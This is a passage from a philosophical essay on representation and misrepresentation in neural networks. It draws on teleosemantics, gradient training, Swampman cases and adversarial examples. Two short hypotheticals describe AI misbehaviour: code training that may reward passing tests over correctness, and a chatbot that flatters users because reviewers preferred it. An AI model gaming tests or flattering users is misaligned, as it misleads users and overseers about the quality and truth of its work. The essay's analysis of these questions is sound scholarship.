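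Herrmann and Levinstein point out that their accuracy requirement corresponds to Harding's information criterion, and their use requirement to Harding's use criterion. Their coherence and uniformity requirements have no counterpart for properties such as grammatical number. Yetman therefore treats their proposal as an account of one kind of representation. He thinks its use requirement would be clearer if it specified a mechanistic role and robust behaviour, as his own does.

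### A proposal from neuroscience

Neuroscientists face the same question about brains, and Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience*, formalise the evidence they look for. The proposal concerns neural responses, but its measures apply to any state R and feature Z:

Sensitivity = I(Z;R) / H(Z)

Specificity = I(Z;R) / H(R)

Invariance to another feature Y = 1 − I(Y;R|Z) / H(R|Z)

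Sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the state removes. Specificity is the share of the state's variation that the feature explains. Invariance is high if another feature explains little of the state's variation that remains once the first feature is known. Pohl and colleagues give the example of a brain response to ripe apples, which isn't invariant to colour if it is stronger for red apples than for equally ripe green ones.

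The number unit and the subject's number each have an entropy of 1 bit, so sensitivity and specificity are both 0.53. Invariance to the nearest noun is 1, the maximum, because the unit's errors don't depend on that noun. If we instead suppose the unit represents the nearest noun, sensitivity and specificity drop to 0.17 and invariance to the subject is 0.57, so all three measures favour the subject.

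Sensitivity and specificity also help exclude the previous layer's activation as a rival, which mutual information alone couldn't do because that activation shares a whole bit with the unit. If the activation could take a million equally likely values, its entropy would be about 20 bits, and the unit's sensitivity to it would be 0.05. They don't solve the disjunction problem, though, because the property "detected plural or singular mistaken for plural" scores 1 on both.

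The fourth desideratum, functionality, is a causal requirement that the state supply later processes with information about the feature, for example by causing a behavioural response to it. Pohl and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment by Salzman, Britten and Newsome, who electrically stimulated neurons that respond most to a certain direction of motion and found that reports of the perceived direction shifted toward it. When intervention is difficult, errors can provide evidence. If the network chooses "is" for plural subjects exactly when the number unit's activation is wrongly low, the unit predicts mistakes that the sentence itself doesn't explain.

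### Three cases

The examples use three versions of the number unit, each in a different network. In the first network, all the weights leading out of the unit are zero, so nothing uses its value. In the second, the layer that chooses the verb uses the value and favours "are" when it is high. In the third, we call it the comma unit, because later layers use its value only to set the probability of a comma. For Herrmann and Levinstein, the table instead assumes a direction in the same position in the network that separates true sentences from false ones.

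| Account | Unread unit | Unit read by the verb-choosing layer | Comma unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harding | No, information without use | Yes, for choosing verbs | No for choosing verbs, possibly yes for predicting the next word |
| Yetman | Conditions not met | Yes, if the verb choice is robust | Conditions not met, unless commas count as number-related |
| Herrmann and Levinstein | Not belief-like | Belief-like as far as it is also accurate, coherent and uniform | Not belief-like |
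| Pohl and colleagues | Sensitive and specific, but not functional | Meets all four to some degree | Depends on which behaviour one measures |

The unread unit doesn't fully qualify as a representation under any of the four accounts, but the reasons differ. Harding's use criterion rules it out. It doesn't meet Yetman's conditions, but he claims only that they are sufficient, so failing them doesn't show that the unit represents nothing. Under his probe test, the unit would even count as carrying exploitable information. Pohl and colleagues would find good evidence on every measure except the causal one. A researcher working at Level 2 of the scheme by Baker and colleagues could call the unit a representation outright, because its information is useful for choosing verbs and is in a usable format. Baker and colleagues remark that whether such a state qualifies may depend on whom you ask or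 why you are asking.

The accounts mostly agree about the unit that the verb-choosing layer reads, provided that it is the only source of the information. Suppose instead that the layer holds two copies of the unit, and either one is enough for the right verb. Baker and colleagues' 2021 neuroscience criteria require that the behaviour fail without the representation, which they call an exclusive causal role, so neither copy qualifies by itself. Harding avoids the problem within a layer, because an intervention has to make every stand-in probe less certain and so has to change both copies. Yetman compares redundancy to a house burned down by a grease fire and a lightning strike at the same time, where each was a cause even though the other would have been enough. On that view, both copies can play a mechanistic role.

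The accounts disagree most about the comma unit. If the task is to choose verbs, removing the unit does no harm, so by Harding's definition it isn't a representation of the subject's number. If the task is to predict the next word, removing it worsens the predictions about commas, and her definition doesn't require the harm to involve grammatical number. The control condition may still catch the error. Suppose the unit really responds to sentence length, which tends to be greater when the subject is plural. A researcher who controlled for length would find that the intervention disturbed the network's information about it, while one who didn't would conclude that the network uses the subject's number.

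Yetman, and Pohl and colleagues, ask instead whether the behaviour is related to the feature. Commas don't seem related to grammatical number, so the unit fails, like the map used to soak up milk. But if plural subjects make commas more likely in the training text, a network that predicts commas from the subject's number is using that information sensibly, and the comma unit might represent number after all. To decide, we would need to know what the unit is about as well as what it does. Harding says that her criteria do little to settle a state's content, and Yetman doesn't say what determines it.

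## Content fixed by function and by training

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. A heart that stops pumping is defective, but one that thumps too quietly to hear may be healthy, because pumping is the heart's function and thumping isn't. Correlations can't capture this distinction, because a correlation summarises how often two things occur together, so a single case can be an exception to it but not a failure. A function sets a standard for each case, and a heart that fails to pump still has the function of pumping.

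Teleosemantics applies this idea to content. If the number unit has the function of being high when the subject is plural, then it is about the subject's number, whatever else it correlates with, and it is wrong when it is high for a singular subject. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, holds that all representations have truth conditions, which divide the ways the world could be into those that make the representation true and those that don't. According to teleosemantics, functions determine these conditions.

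According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, defenders of these theories usually take a thing's function to be whatever natural selection, or some similar process, selected it for. A heart's function is to pump, for example, because earlier hearts kept their owners alive by pumping. Theorists disagree about whether a state's function concerns its causes or its effects.

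### Four accounts of one frog

A frog snaps its tongue at small dark things moving past it. In its pond these are nearly always flies, but it will also snap at a pellet that an experimenter throws. The same brain state drives the tongue in both cases, and the main theories disagree about whether that state misrepresents the pellet.

Dretske's 1988 book *Explaining Behavior* describes an animal that needs to make some movement M whenever a condition F holds. It needs an internal state C that indicates F and causes M. Learning can make C cause M. If the animal gets food when it makes the movement under condition F, and nothing otherwise, a state that indicates F will come to control the movement. Dretske calls this recruiting an indicator. C now causes M because C indicated F, which gives C the function of indicating F. C therefore represents F even when something else activates it. If M is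 snapping at a fly with the tongue, a passing fly triggers the snap, but C controls the tongue because of what C indicated in the past.

A frog that had learned to snap by getting fed would have a state that represents food, and it would mistake the pellet for food. Real frogs need little or no learning to snap. Dretske thought that evolution explains why there are animals with such instinctive connections between state and behaviour, but that what the state indicates doesn't explain why a particular frog snaps. He therefore attributed beliefs only to creatures that learn.

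In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Ruth Millikan focuses on the consumer, the part of the system that takes the state as input and acts on it. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* summarises her view of descriptive representations, on which the producer's function is to make a sign that matches some state of affairs so that the consumer can perform its own task. The frog's consumer is the mechanism that launches the tongue to get food into the stomach. In the cases that explain why frogs still have this mechanism, there was food where the tongue landed. The state's content is therefore that there is food at that place, and the pellet makes it false.

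Millikan's account doesn't require the state to be reliable. Beavers slap the water with their tails to warn of danger, and other beavers dive. If a needless dive does little harm and a missed predator is fatal, the signal can benefit beavers even when nineteen slaps in twenty are false alarms. The slap still means danger, because diving in response to it saved beavers only when danger was present.

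Karen Neander focuses on the producer instead. In *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), she holds that a perceptual state represents whatever the perceptual system has the function of responding to by producing that state. A system can respond only to properties that affect it. Size, darkness and movement affect the frog's retina, but being nutritious doesn't, so the content is something like "small dark moving thing". The state is then correct about the pellet, even though the frog gains nothing by eating it. It would be wrong if a damaged visual system produced it in response to a large stationary shape. Neander argues that this fits how neuroscientists explain vision, since they vary the stimulus to work out what an animal's cells detect. The cells also respond to a pattern on the retina, but Neander takes the object to be the content because the frog responds to the pattern as a means of responding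 to the object.

Nicholas Shea's varitel semantics, from his 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science*, allows several sources of function and several relations between a state and the world. Its central notion is the task function, an outcome that the system produces robustly, from a range of inputs and in varied circumstances, and that some process has stabilised. According to Williams, Shea discusses three such processes: natural selection, contribution to the persistence of an individual system, and learning from feedback.

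On Shea's account, an internal state represents something if it stands in an exploitable relation to that thing, such as a correlation or a structural correspondence, and the relation helps to explain how the system performs a task function. Harding notes that the information must play an "unmediated" role in that explanation. For example, the state that leads a frog to snap at flies may also correlate with warm weather, because flies are more common then. This helps the frog only because the state also correlates with flies, so the state doesn't represent the weather. According to Williams, the frog's disposition to snap at little black things became stable because those things tended to be flies, or nutritious objects. The frog's task is to catch flies, or nutritious objects, and it fails when it catches a pellet.

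A poisonous fly separates some accounts that agree about the pellet:

| Account | What fixes the content | The frog's state is about | Pellet | Poisonous fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | What the state indicated when learning recruited it | Food, if the frog learned to snap | Wrong | Wrong |
| Millikan | What had to hold for the consumer to succeed | Food | Wrong | Wrong |
| Neander | What the producer has the function of responding to | A small dark moving thing | Right | Right |
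| Shea | The relation that explains success at the task | A fly, or a nutritious object | Wrong | Right for "fly", wrong for "nutritious object" |

These theorists can agree about what the cells respond to, what the frog does next and how frogs evolved, and still disagree about which of these facts should determine the content. Someone who wants to know how the frog sees has reason to prefer Neander's answer, while someone who wants to know why its behaviour usually succeeds has reason to prefer Millikan's or Shea's.

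### How training recruits a unit

Biologists have to infer a frog's evolutionary history, but developers can record a network's history and work out exactly what each training step does.

Take the number unit, with a value u of +1 or −1, and the weight w on its link to the part of the network that chooses between "are" and "is". Suppose the probability the network gives to "are" is p = 1/(1 + e^(−wu)), and let y be 1 if "are" is the next word in the training text and 0 if "is" comes next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the actual word, and its derivative is

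∂L/∂w = (p − y)u.

Gradient descent therefore replaces w with w + η(y − p)u. If w starts at 0, then p is initially 0.5 in every sentence, so the weight goes up by 0.5η when the unit matches the verb (u = +1 before "are" or u = −1 before "is") and down by 0.5η when it doesn't. If writers always use the right verb, the unit matches in 90% of sentences, so at first the weight rises by an average of 0.4η per sentence. It settles at w = ln 9 ≈ 2.2, where the network gives the matching verb a probability of 90%. If the unit matched only half the time, the weight would stay around 0.

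This is close to what Dretske described. The unit controls the verb because it indicated which verb was right. The derivation also applies to an unread unit. If all the weights out of a unit have been zero throughout training, its value has never affected the loss, so the gradient has never shaped what it responds to. Even if it correlates well with the subject's number, training hasn't given it the function of indicating that number.

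Training doesn't fully settle the unit's content, though, because the update depends only on u and y, and the formula has no term for the subject. If a writer mistakenly types "The keys to the cabinet is" and the unit is high, the accounts can differ on whether the unit is correct. On Neander's account, it is correct if its function is to respond to plural subjects, since this subject is plural. On Millikan's account, the content depends on what the consumer needs. During this training, the consumer's task was to give a high probability to the verb that actually came next, so the unit's content would be that a plural verb is coming, which is false here. On Shea's account, the content depends on how the network succeeds. If the best explanation of its success includes finding the subject's number as a step towards predicting the verb, the unit can represent that number. If the network only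 links certain words directly to verb forms, the unit is more plausibly about the verb.

### Selection without variants

Natural selection works on a population whose members vary. Some leave more offspring than others, and the traits responsible become more common. The number unit's weight came from gradient descent, which adjusts a single set of weights without any reproduction. If functions require selection among variants, a trained network has no functions.

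Training compares alternative values of a weight only by calculation. When a training step raises a weight w from 0.50 to 0.51, no network with the value 0.51 has yet run, and the step relies on the slope of the loss at 0.50. A heart exists because earlier hearts pumped, but nothing that a weight of 0.51 did explains why w has that value.

Rosa Cao, a philosopher at Stanford, sees natural selection and training as instances of one pattern. In training, an objective function takes the place of fitness, and gradient descent takes the place of "differential reproduction or retention". Retention matters because learning in a single brain doesn't need offspring either. In Dretske's animal, some connections grow stronger because of what followed when they were active. Anyone who denies that networks have functions because they lack competing variants has to explain why the animal's learning confers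 functions, or deny that it does.

The point about calculation is also weaker than it looks. The gradient depends on u and p, the values of the unit and the output for an actual sentence, and on the verb that followed. With w at 0.50, the link did push the network toward "are", and "are" did come next. Once w is 0.51, the next step depends on what the network does with that value. So although each change is based on a prediction, the weight after thousands of steps depends on many actual outcomes.

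Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

w ← w − η(∂L/∂w + λw),

where λ is a small constant. If a link stops lowering the loss, its weight drifts toward zero. A link that has kept a large weight through a long period of training has done so because the loss kept pushing the weight back up, so its effect explains its persistence. This resembles Shea's condition that an outcome contributes to a system's persistence, applied to one part of the system.

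Harding observes that selection also acts on populations of models, because less successful ones quickly become obsolete. But this selection can't easily give a function to a single unit in a network. Evolution can select for parts of an organism because those parts vary across vast numbers of individuals over many generations, while developers choose among a few models that differ in many ways at once.

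If any process that keeps things because of what they do can give them functions, then gradient descent can give functions to parts of a network. But some parts of a trained network may have none. For example, a unit may respond to a property only because of its random starting weights, without that response ever having affected the loss.

### Pre-training, feedback and prompts

Large language models usually go through several kinds of training, and each could give their internal states different functions. BERT, for example, was pre-trained to fill in hidden words and later trained on grammaticality labels to judge whole sentences. A state that tracks part of speech might have been useful for both tasks.

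Pre-training rewards probable continuations of a text. Williams argues that it doesn't select against the most likely continuation when that continuation is false or incoherent. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people hear about it and the model receives no further training. "Warsaw" is then a mistake if the model's task is to name the capital, but still a success if its task is to predict the most likely next word.

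Williams contrasts this with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Reviewers compare pairs of responses to a prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the reviewers' preferences. They then adjust the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reviewers judge what responses mean, so this stage can stabilise a disposition to answer appropriately as well as to continue text in a likely way.

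The frog's problem returns here, because several properties of a good response tend to occur together. A response may be true, reviewers may believe it is true, and the reward model may give it a high score. Only the score enters the update, but the truth affects the reviewers' beliefs, which affect the score through the comparisons they made earlier. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Mollo and Millière that fine-tuning can select internal states for their contribution to outputs that meet norms such as factual accuracy. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues instead that features in a pre-trained model represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them toward human beliefs. On both views, fine-tuning changes the standard that the states have to meet, but the views differ on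 whether the new standard extends beyond text and opinion.

Some developers replace the reviewers with automated feedback. If another language model rates the responses, the chain gets longer, because that model's ratings depend on its own training. The chain is shorter if a program runs the model's code against a set of tests, because the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer. This process could stabilise dispositions to write code that passes the tests. Whether it also stabilises a disposition to write correct code depends on how often the test results in training match the code's correctness.

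Learning within a prompt is harder to classify. If a user writes several English words with their French translations and then adds another English word, a language model will often supply the translation, though its weights haven't changed. Harding finds it unclear whether this counts as a stabilising process. In the simplest case it may not, because the examples shape the model's activations before it has produced any answer, so it has had no feedback. In a longer conversation, a user may reject some answers and accept others, and the model may adjust. That is closer to learning from feedback, though what the model has learned is lost when the conversation ends.

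Millikan's account suggests another way for a new state to get a function. Her chameleon has a mechanism whose function is to match its skin to its surroundings. On a surface no chameleon has ever sat on, its skin may take on a pattern no chameleon has ever had. That pattern still has the function of matching the surface, and this function derives from the function of the mechanism. Similarly, if training stabilised a mechanism that adapts activations to the task in the prompt, a new activation could get a derived function from it. The function would come from training even though the task was new.

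### What a word embedding is about

Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* (2026) works out a consumer-based account in detail for one algorithm. An embedding is a vector that stands in for a word inside a program. According to Umeå University's announcement of an earlier talk with the same title, the algorithm is Word2Vec, which Tomáš Mikolov introduced in 2013, and Mallory starts there because it is fairly simple, with no attention or fine-tuning.

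In a common version of Word2Vec, every word w has a vector v_w, and every word c has a second vector u_c for its role as a neighbour. Training raises the product v_w·u_c for pairs of words that occur close together in a text. For each real pair, it also lowers the product for k pairs of w with a randomly chosen word. In 2014, Levy and Goldberg showed that, if the vectors are long enough, the best value is

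v_w·u_c = ln [P(w,c) / (P(w)P(c))] − ln k.

The first term is the logarithm of how much more often the two words occur together than they would by chance. Scarantino uses this measure for the information in a single signal. If "Ontario" occurs near "Toronto" eight times as often as chance predicts, and k is 5, the product should be ln 8 − ln 5 ≈ 0.47.

Mallory concludes that the descriptive contents of embeddings are facts about the contexts in which words appear. Word2Vec's training supports this reading, because the consumer of the embeddings is the step that multiplies the vectors to predict neighbouring words, and its success depends on which words occur together. On this account, the embedding of "Toronto" is about the word's contexts, not about the city. Mallory also separates the content of an embedding from the contents of its features. Word2Vec supports this distinction too, because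 rotating all the vectors in the same way changes their coordinates but not their products. The consumer would make the same predictions, so a single coordinate has no fixed role.

Mallory argues further that embeddings are what Millikan calls pushmi-pullyu representations, which are descriptive and directive at once. The frog's state, for example, might mean both that there is food at a certain place and that the frog should snap there. An embedding would describe a word's usual neighbours and direct the algorithm to predict them. Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that adding this idea to the core of teleosemantics makes every representation pushmi-pullyu, which removes one of the main motivations for the category. If that is right, calling embeddings pushmi-pullyu does little to distinguish them from other representations, though Mallory's claim about their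 descriptive content doesn't depend on that label.

In Word2Vec, the training objective comes close to determining an embedding's content, because only one multiplication separates the embedding from the prediction. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring from the training objective that large language models only predict tokens. They object that developers fine-tune most models for other purposes, and that a learning objective doesn't completely describe the system it produced. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* also argues against the claim that language models can't represent the world because their training rewards only predicting the next word.

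Natural selection favours whatever increases reproduction, but a frog's visual states aren't about reproduction, even though they contributed to it by helping the frog catch flies. Similarly, a network may be trained to predict the next token while one of its units has the function of tracking whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, because doing so improved the predictions. Millière and Buckner suggest that next-token prediction puts strong pressure on a model's internal states to track the syntactic roles of words. That pressure doesn't show that any particular unit has such a content, which still depends on what the unit contributed during training.

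### Networks without a history

Theories that derive content from history have the odd consequence that a system's past affects what its present states are about. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)* (1998) gives this as the reason these theories are controversial. In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and produces, by chance, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human being. The duplicate, known as Swampman, behaves exactly like an ordinary person, but nothing in his brain has been through evolution or learning. Landau and Keren use the case to ask whether artificial systems need the right history.

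Suppose a developer gives a new network random starting weights that happen to match those of a trained language model exactly. The two networks give the same output for every prompt, and any probe or intervention would produce the same result on both. But on the accounts of Dretske, Millikan and Neander, the new network's number unit doesn't represent anything, because no learning or selection process gave it that function.

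Shea's view is less strict. According to Landau and Keren, he accepts that Swampman has no settled contents at first, but holds that he acquires them as he interacts with his surroundings and learns from feedback. A chance network with fixed weights wouldn't learn this way, but it might still qualify through Shea's persistence condition if people kept it running because its answers were good. Its number unit would then come to represent something without any change to the network.

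Defenders of historical theories can reply that the two networks differ in what explains their success. The trained network's unit controls the verb because it matched the right verb over many sentences. The chance network works the same way, but its mechanism suits English only by coincidence. This reply justifies an interest in history, but the difference doesn't help predict what the networks will do with the next sentence.

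An exact copy of a trained network differs from the chance network. Developers train a model once and then copy its weights to many machines, so the copies never go through training themselves. They contain the same numbers as the chance network, but only because training produced those numbers in the original. Millikan's theory gives the copies functions, since it assigns functions to things that reproduce earlier ones, as a new heart does. For Dretske, whether the copies' states have content depends on what counts as the individual that learned. If it is the machine, the copies never learned anything, but if it is the set of weights, which can run on many machines, they share the original's history. The second answer seems better, because otherwise a model would lose all its contents whenever someone moved it to a new server.

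The forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* traces the history further back. Gradient descent optimised the language model, a human optimised the gradient-descent algorithm, and evolution optimised the human. According to the post, the theory of meaning doesn't need to include this chain. The chance network lacks the last link, since nothing optimised its weights.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes to drop training history. A system has a deployment function to do X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. A component has a deployment function if it contributes to what the whole system is for. Clint Hurshman argued in 2024 that the parts of a neural network have no functions derived from intentions, because engineers don't know what those parts do and so can't intend them to do anything. The 2026 paper responds with an analogy to Roman concrete, which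 resists seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures. The Romans couldn't have known this, but forming the plates was still the minerals' function because it contributed to what the Romans made the concrete for.

On this view, the chance network's number unit has a function as soon as someone uses the network to write English. The main argument for it is that interpretability researchers want to explain how models perform the tasks people now use them for, and training may have stabilised something else. But content then depends on people's intentions, which already have content. Accepting the view therefore means giving up the aim of explaining representation without presupposing content, at least for machines.

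Deployment functions also fit some research better than others. They suit a study of why a chatbot answers factual questions wrongly, since people use it to get right answers, but they are less suited to research on components that produce behaviour nobody asked for. Suppose a chatbot flatters its users because reviewers tended to prefer flattering answers, even though neither its developers nor its users want flattery. A component that detects what the user would like to hear serves no purpose that anyone has for the system, so it has no deployment function. Its training history, however, explains both why it is there and what it detects.

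## Misrepresentation

A state can fail to perform its function, and many philosophers regard this possibility of error as a mark of representation because it distinguishes beliefs and sentences from mere indicators. Smoke without a fire doesn't indicate fire, but someone who wrongly believes that a house is burning still has a belief about the house.

Harding has a further reason for making misrepresentation one of her three criteria. If a network succeeds at a task because it uses information about some property, then misusing that information should explain why it fails on a particular input, and people often study networks to correct their failures. She also distinguishes misrepresenting a property from not representing it. If BERT's activations carried no information about parts of speech, BERT couldn't misrepresent "waltzes" as a verb. For BERT to do so, its activations must carry this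 information in general, and its later layers must process the activation for "waltzes" as they process the activations for verbs.

### The disjunction problem

The number unit is high for 90% of plural subjects and 10% of singular ones. Suppose that it responds to a final "s" on the subject. It is then high for "The keys" and "The news" but low for "The children". The natural description is that the unit represents plural subjects and misrepresents "news" and "children".

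In 1984, the philosopher Jerry Fodor asked what justifies a description like this. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a brain state occurs when a person sees a dog, and sometimes when they see a fox in bad light. If the state means "dog", the person has mistaken the fox for a dog. But if it means whatever causes it, it means "dog or fox", and the person was right. This is the disjunction problem. *Covariance II*, a discussion of Fodor's theory, pairs it with the opposite problem, that not all cats cause the symbol for cats. The number unit has both problems, since "news" raises its activation and "children" doesn't.

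If the unit represents "a plural with a final 's' or a singular with a final 's'", its content no longer explains the network's mistakes. When the network writes "The news are", the unit is correct on this reading, and the error is in the later layers, which treat the disjunction as if it meant "plural". The same reasoning could explain away any error.

The problem also arises without error. Someone who hears "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" may think of dogs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out that this person hasn't made a mistake, but that a causal theory still has to explain why the thought is about dogs and not about the question.

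### Breaking the tie

One proposal is to count only what causes the state in normal conditions, which excludes the fox in bad light. But "The news is good" is an ordinary sentence, so the proposal doesn't help with the number unit.

Fodor's own solution is asymmetric dependence. Foxes cause the dog state only because dogs do, whereas dogs would cause it even if foxes didn't. The link from foxes therefore depends on the link from dogs, but not the reverse, so the state represents dogs. The dependence has to hold at a single time. Otherwise, salivation in Pavlov's dogs would mean food, because the bell causes it only as a result of earlier feeding.

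*Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* argues that we have to consider whether the links meet these conditions in actual cases, and that imagining cases in which they do isn't enough. With a network, we can at least say what breaking a link would involve. Suppose someone edits the weights so that plural nouns no longer raise the number unit. The simplest edit removes the unit's response to a final "s", so "news" stops raising it too. If the edit instead makes an exception for "news", plurals still raise the unit. By this test, the unit represents plurals and misrepresents "news" as plural.

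But we could also break the link by changing English so that plurals no longer ended in "s". A final "s" would still raise the unit's value, but plurals wouldn't. By this test, the unit represents a final "s", and its response to "news" is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same objection about the image of a dog on the retina. It adds that if a state has many such cues, there may be no single link on which the others depend. Electrodes that trigger the brain state directly are also a problem, because their effect doesn't depend on dogs. The same is true when a researcher sets the number unit to +1, because the effect doesn't depend on plurals.

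Theories of function base a state's content on how the state came to have its effects. Against Dretske's appeal to learning, Fodor objected that learning has no clear end, and that a fox shown to the learner before it ended would have triggered the state too. The first objection is weak against a network whose weights developers freeze at a known step. The second still applies, since "news" raised the unit's activation throughout training. But each time this happened before "is", the update weakened the link from the unit to "are". Sentences with plural verbs made that link strong, which gives a reason, independent of anyone's intentions, to leave "news" out of the content.

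Baker and colleagues assumed a task to decide whether a brain area misrepresents a face-like electrical outlet. They also describe a way to decide by assuming a limited decoder. The area's activity might in principle separate faces from outlets, but only along a curved boundary. If the rest of the brain can use only straight boundaries, some outlets will fall on the wrong side, and those count as misrepresentations. Researchers have to guess the decoder's limits in a brain, but in a neural network they know the next layer's weights exactly, so they can check which activations that layer treats alike.

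All of these solutions take the usual or successful cases as the standard, which makes it hard for a state to be wrong all the time. *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation* (Mendelovici 2012) argues that this is a serious problem. It could turn out that nothing is coloured, and then our colour experiences would always be wrong in the same way. *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation* (Mendelovici 2016) reports that Artiga agrees that teleosemantics can't allow clean cases of this kind but denies that this counts against it. A similar question arises for a language model whose training text always repeats the same myth. If the model's states are about what people write, it has learned something true.

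### Harding's test

Harding's test for misrepresentation starts from a property that the researcher has chosen, so it doesn't need to say what fixes a state's content. It uses the same set G of probes that stand in for the later layers. Let p be the true distribution over the property's values for an input. If the subject is plural, p gives "plural" a probability of 1. A *correct* intervention c changes the activation h so that

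KL(p ‖ g(c(h))) < KL(p ‖ g(h)) for every successful probe g in G,

which means that every stand-in moves closer to the truth. It also has to meet the control condition, leaving the stand-ins for other properties roughly where they were. The activation misrepresents the property if this intervention improves the network's output.

In "The children in the garden", the number unit is at −1. A good probe gives "plural" a probability of 10%, so the divergence from the truth is log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 3.32 bits. Setting the unit to +1 raises the probability to 90% and reduces the divergence to 0.15 bits. With the trained weight given earlier, the network's probability for "are" also rises from 10% to 90%. Because the output improves, the unit misrepresented the subject's number. For "waltzes", a researcher would change an activation until the stand-ins output "noun", and the explanation holds up if BERT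 then gives "grammatical" a higher probability.

Activation patching can't replace this test. A patch would copy in the activation for a noun from another sentence, which only helps if we already know that activation is right. Even then, the patch would show what BERT does with a state from another case, but we want to know what BERT would have done if it had represented "waltzes" correctly.

Harding's criterion requires that error be possible in principle, so it also excludes one kind of disjunction. If the unit represented "whatever raises this unit", no activation could misrepresent that property. The criterion allows "a subject with a final 's'", since a typo or a rare word might fail to raise the unit. It therefore rules out properties defined by the state itself, but doesn't settle whether the unit represents grammatical number or spelling.

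The test is least informative close to the output. In a network's last layers, an activation may encode only the word the network is about to produce. Changing it to encode the right word will always improve the output, even if nothing in the network represented the fact in question.

### Objections from wrong maps and knowledge

Yetman leaves misrepresentation out of his conditions for representation. His main argument is that a system can succeed with an incorrect representation and fail with a correct one. Suppose a map of Toronto shows the highways correctly and everything else incorrectly. A driver who uses only the highways will do as well with this map as with a perfect one, but a driver who holds a correct map upside down can fail. Yetman concludes that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves, because what happens also depends on how the system uses the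 representation.

This is a good objection to using failure as evidence of error. Correcting the side streets on the map wouldn't improve the highway driver's trip, so Harding's test would find no misrepresentation. It would find one if the driver had to reach a house on a side street, so a researcher looking for errors has to test tasks that depend on the part that may be wrong. Yetman anticipates this reply and rejects it, along with Harding's reliance on tasks in general.

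But the example doesn't show that a representation could be incapable of error, which is what Harding's criterion excludes, because it depends on the map being wrong about the side streets. A theory still has to explain why this is a bad map of Toronto and not a good map of some other arrangement of streets, and Yetman's four conditions don't explain this.

His other objection is that knowledge can't be false. Nobody can know that Paris is in Germany, for example. Since knowledge is presumably a kind of representation, he concludes that a representation doesn't have to be capable of being false. This argument confuses a state with a description of it. We call a belief knowledge only if it is true, but the same belief could have been false. Someone's belief that a shop is open may count as knowledge, but it would have been false if the owner had closed early.

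### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. For example, an altered photograph of a dog still looks like a dog, but the network outputs "cat". The network seems to misrepresent the dog.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave a reason to doubt this. They proposed that ordinary datasets contain "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label well but that people can't interpret and small changes to an image can destroy. To test this, they altered images so that a classifier assigned a chosen wrong label, then gave the images that label. To a person, the resulting dataset looks mislabelled, with dogs labelled "cat", for example. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020)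 reports that networks trained only on the altered images generalised well to new, natural ones, and that removing non-robust features from the training images made networks harder to fool but less accurate on natural images.

If the altered dog image contains a pattern that really is associated with cats, the network has detected something real. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* suggests that people may miss such patterns because our eyesight isn't sharp enough or because we can't grasp details spread across a whole image. It also raises the question of whether we would use these patterns to categorise things if we could see them. This is the disjunction problem again, with "cat" and "cat or cat-like pattern" as the candidate contents.

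One state in a network can be correct while another is wrong. A barometer in a vacuum chamber reads the pressure correctly, but a sailor who took the reading as a storm warning would be wrong. Likewise, if a network's task is to name the animal in a photograph of a dog, an early state may correctly indicate the visual pattern while a later state that stands for "cat" is wrong.

Whether the network has correctly detected anything depends on the image. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes patterns that look meaningless alone but are tied to visible features from patterns that are just artefacts of the dataset. A network that responds to the first kind has learned something about how cats look, while one that responds to the second has learned something about a collection of photographs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds that some altered images,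 which it calls "adversarial bugs", don't rely on predictive patterns, and attributes them to blind spots in one network's weights. For these images there is no correct detection, so it seems right to call the result a plain error about the object.

### False statements by language models

When a language model makes a false statement, it may have a wrong internal state, a right one that later layers override, or no state about the fact. Because the output is the same in each case, several experiments in 2026 looked inside models to tell the cases apart.

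*The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) gives the best evidence that an internal state can be wrong. The study tracked the activation that four language models used to answer short factual questions. For the first half to two thirds of the layers, this activation carried only a weak trace of the answer, and moving it almost never produced the right answer. The answer then appeared at a single layer. After that, activations for all questions with the same answer clustered around one point, and moving an activation to another cluster changed the reply. Wrong answers formed in the same way as right ones. When a model nearly got a question right, the right answer ranked second at the layer where its answer appeared.

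*Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) also found errors that formed early. It examined 73 sound clips that a model understood correctly from the recording but got wrong when it had only its own written caption, because the caption left out the decisive detail. Most of the wrong answers formed at about the depth where right answers usually do, and later layers didn't revise them. The model was wrong about these clips, though its answers may have been sensible guesses from the captions.

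Other experiments suggest that models can override a correct internal state. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that, for some questions about well-known subjects, the correct answer was among the model's top two to five candidates until three layers before the end, and then fell. In one case, the model confused the spy novelists Ian Fleming and John le Carré. It gave the wrong one a probability of 0.995, while the right one dropped from rank 5 to rank 64. But a name can rank highly in a middle layer without being represented as the answer, since any spy novelist might rank highly when the question is about spy novels.

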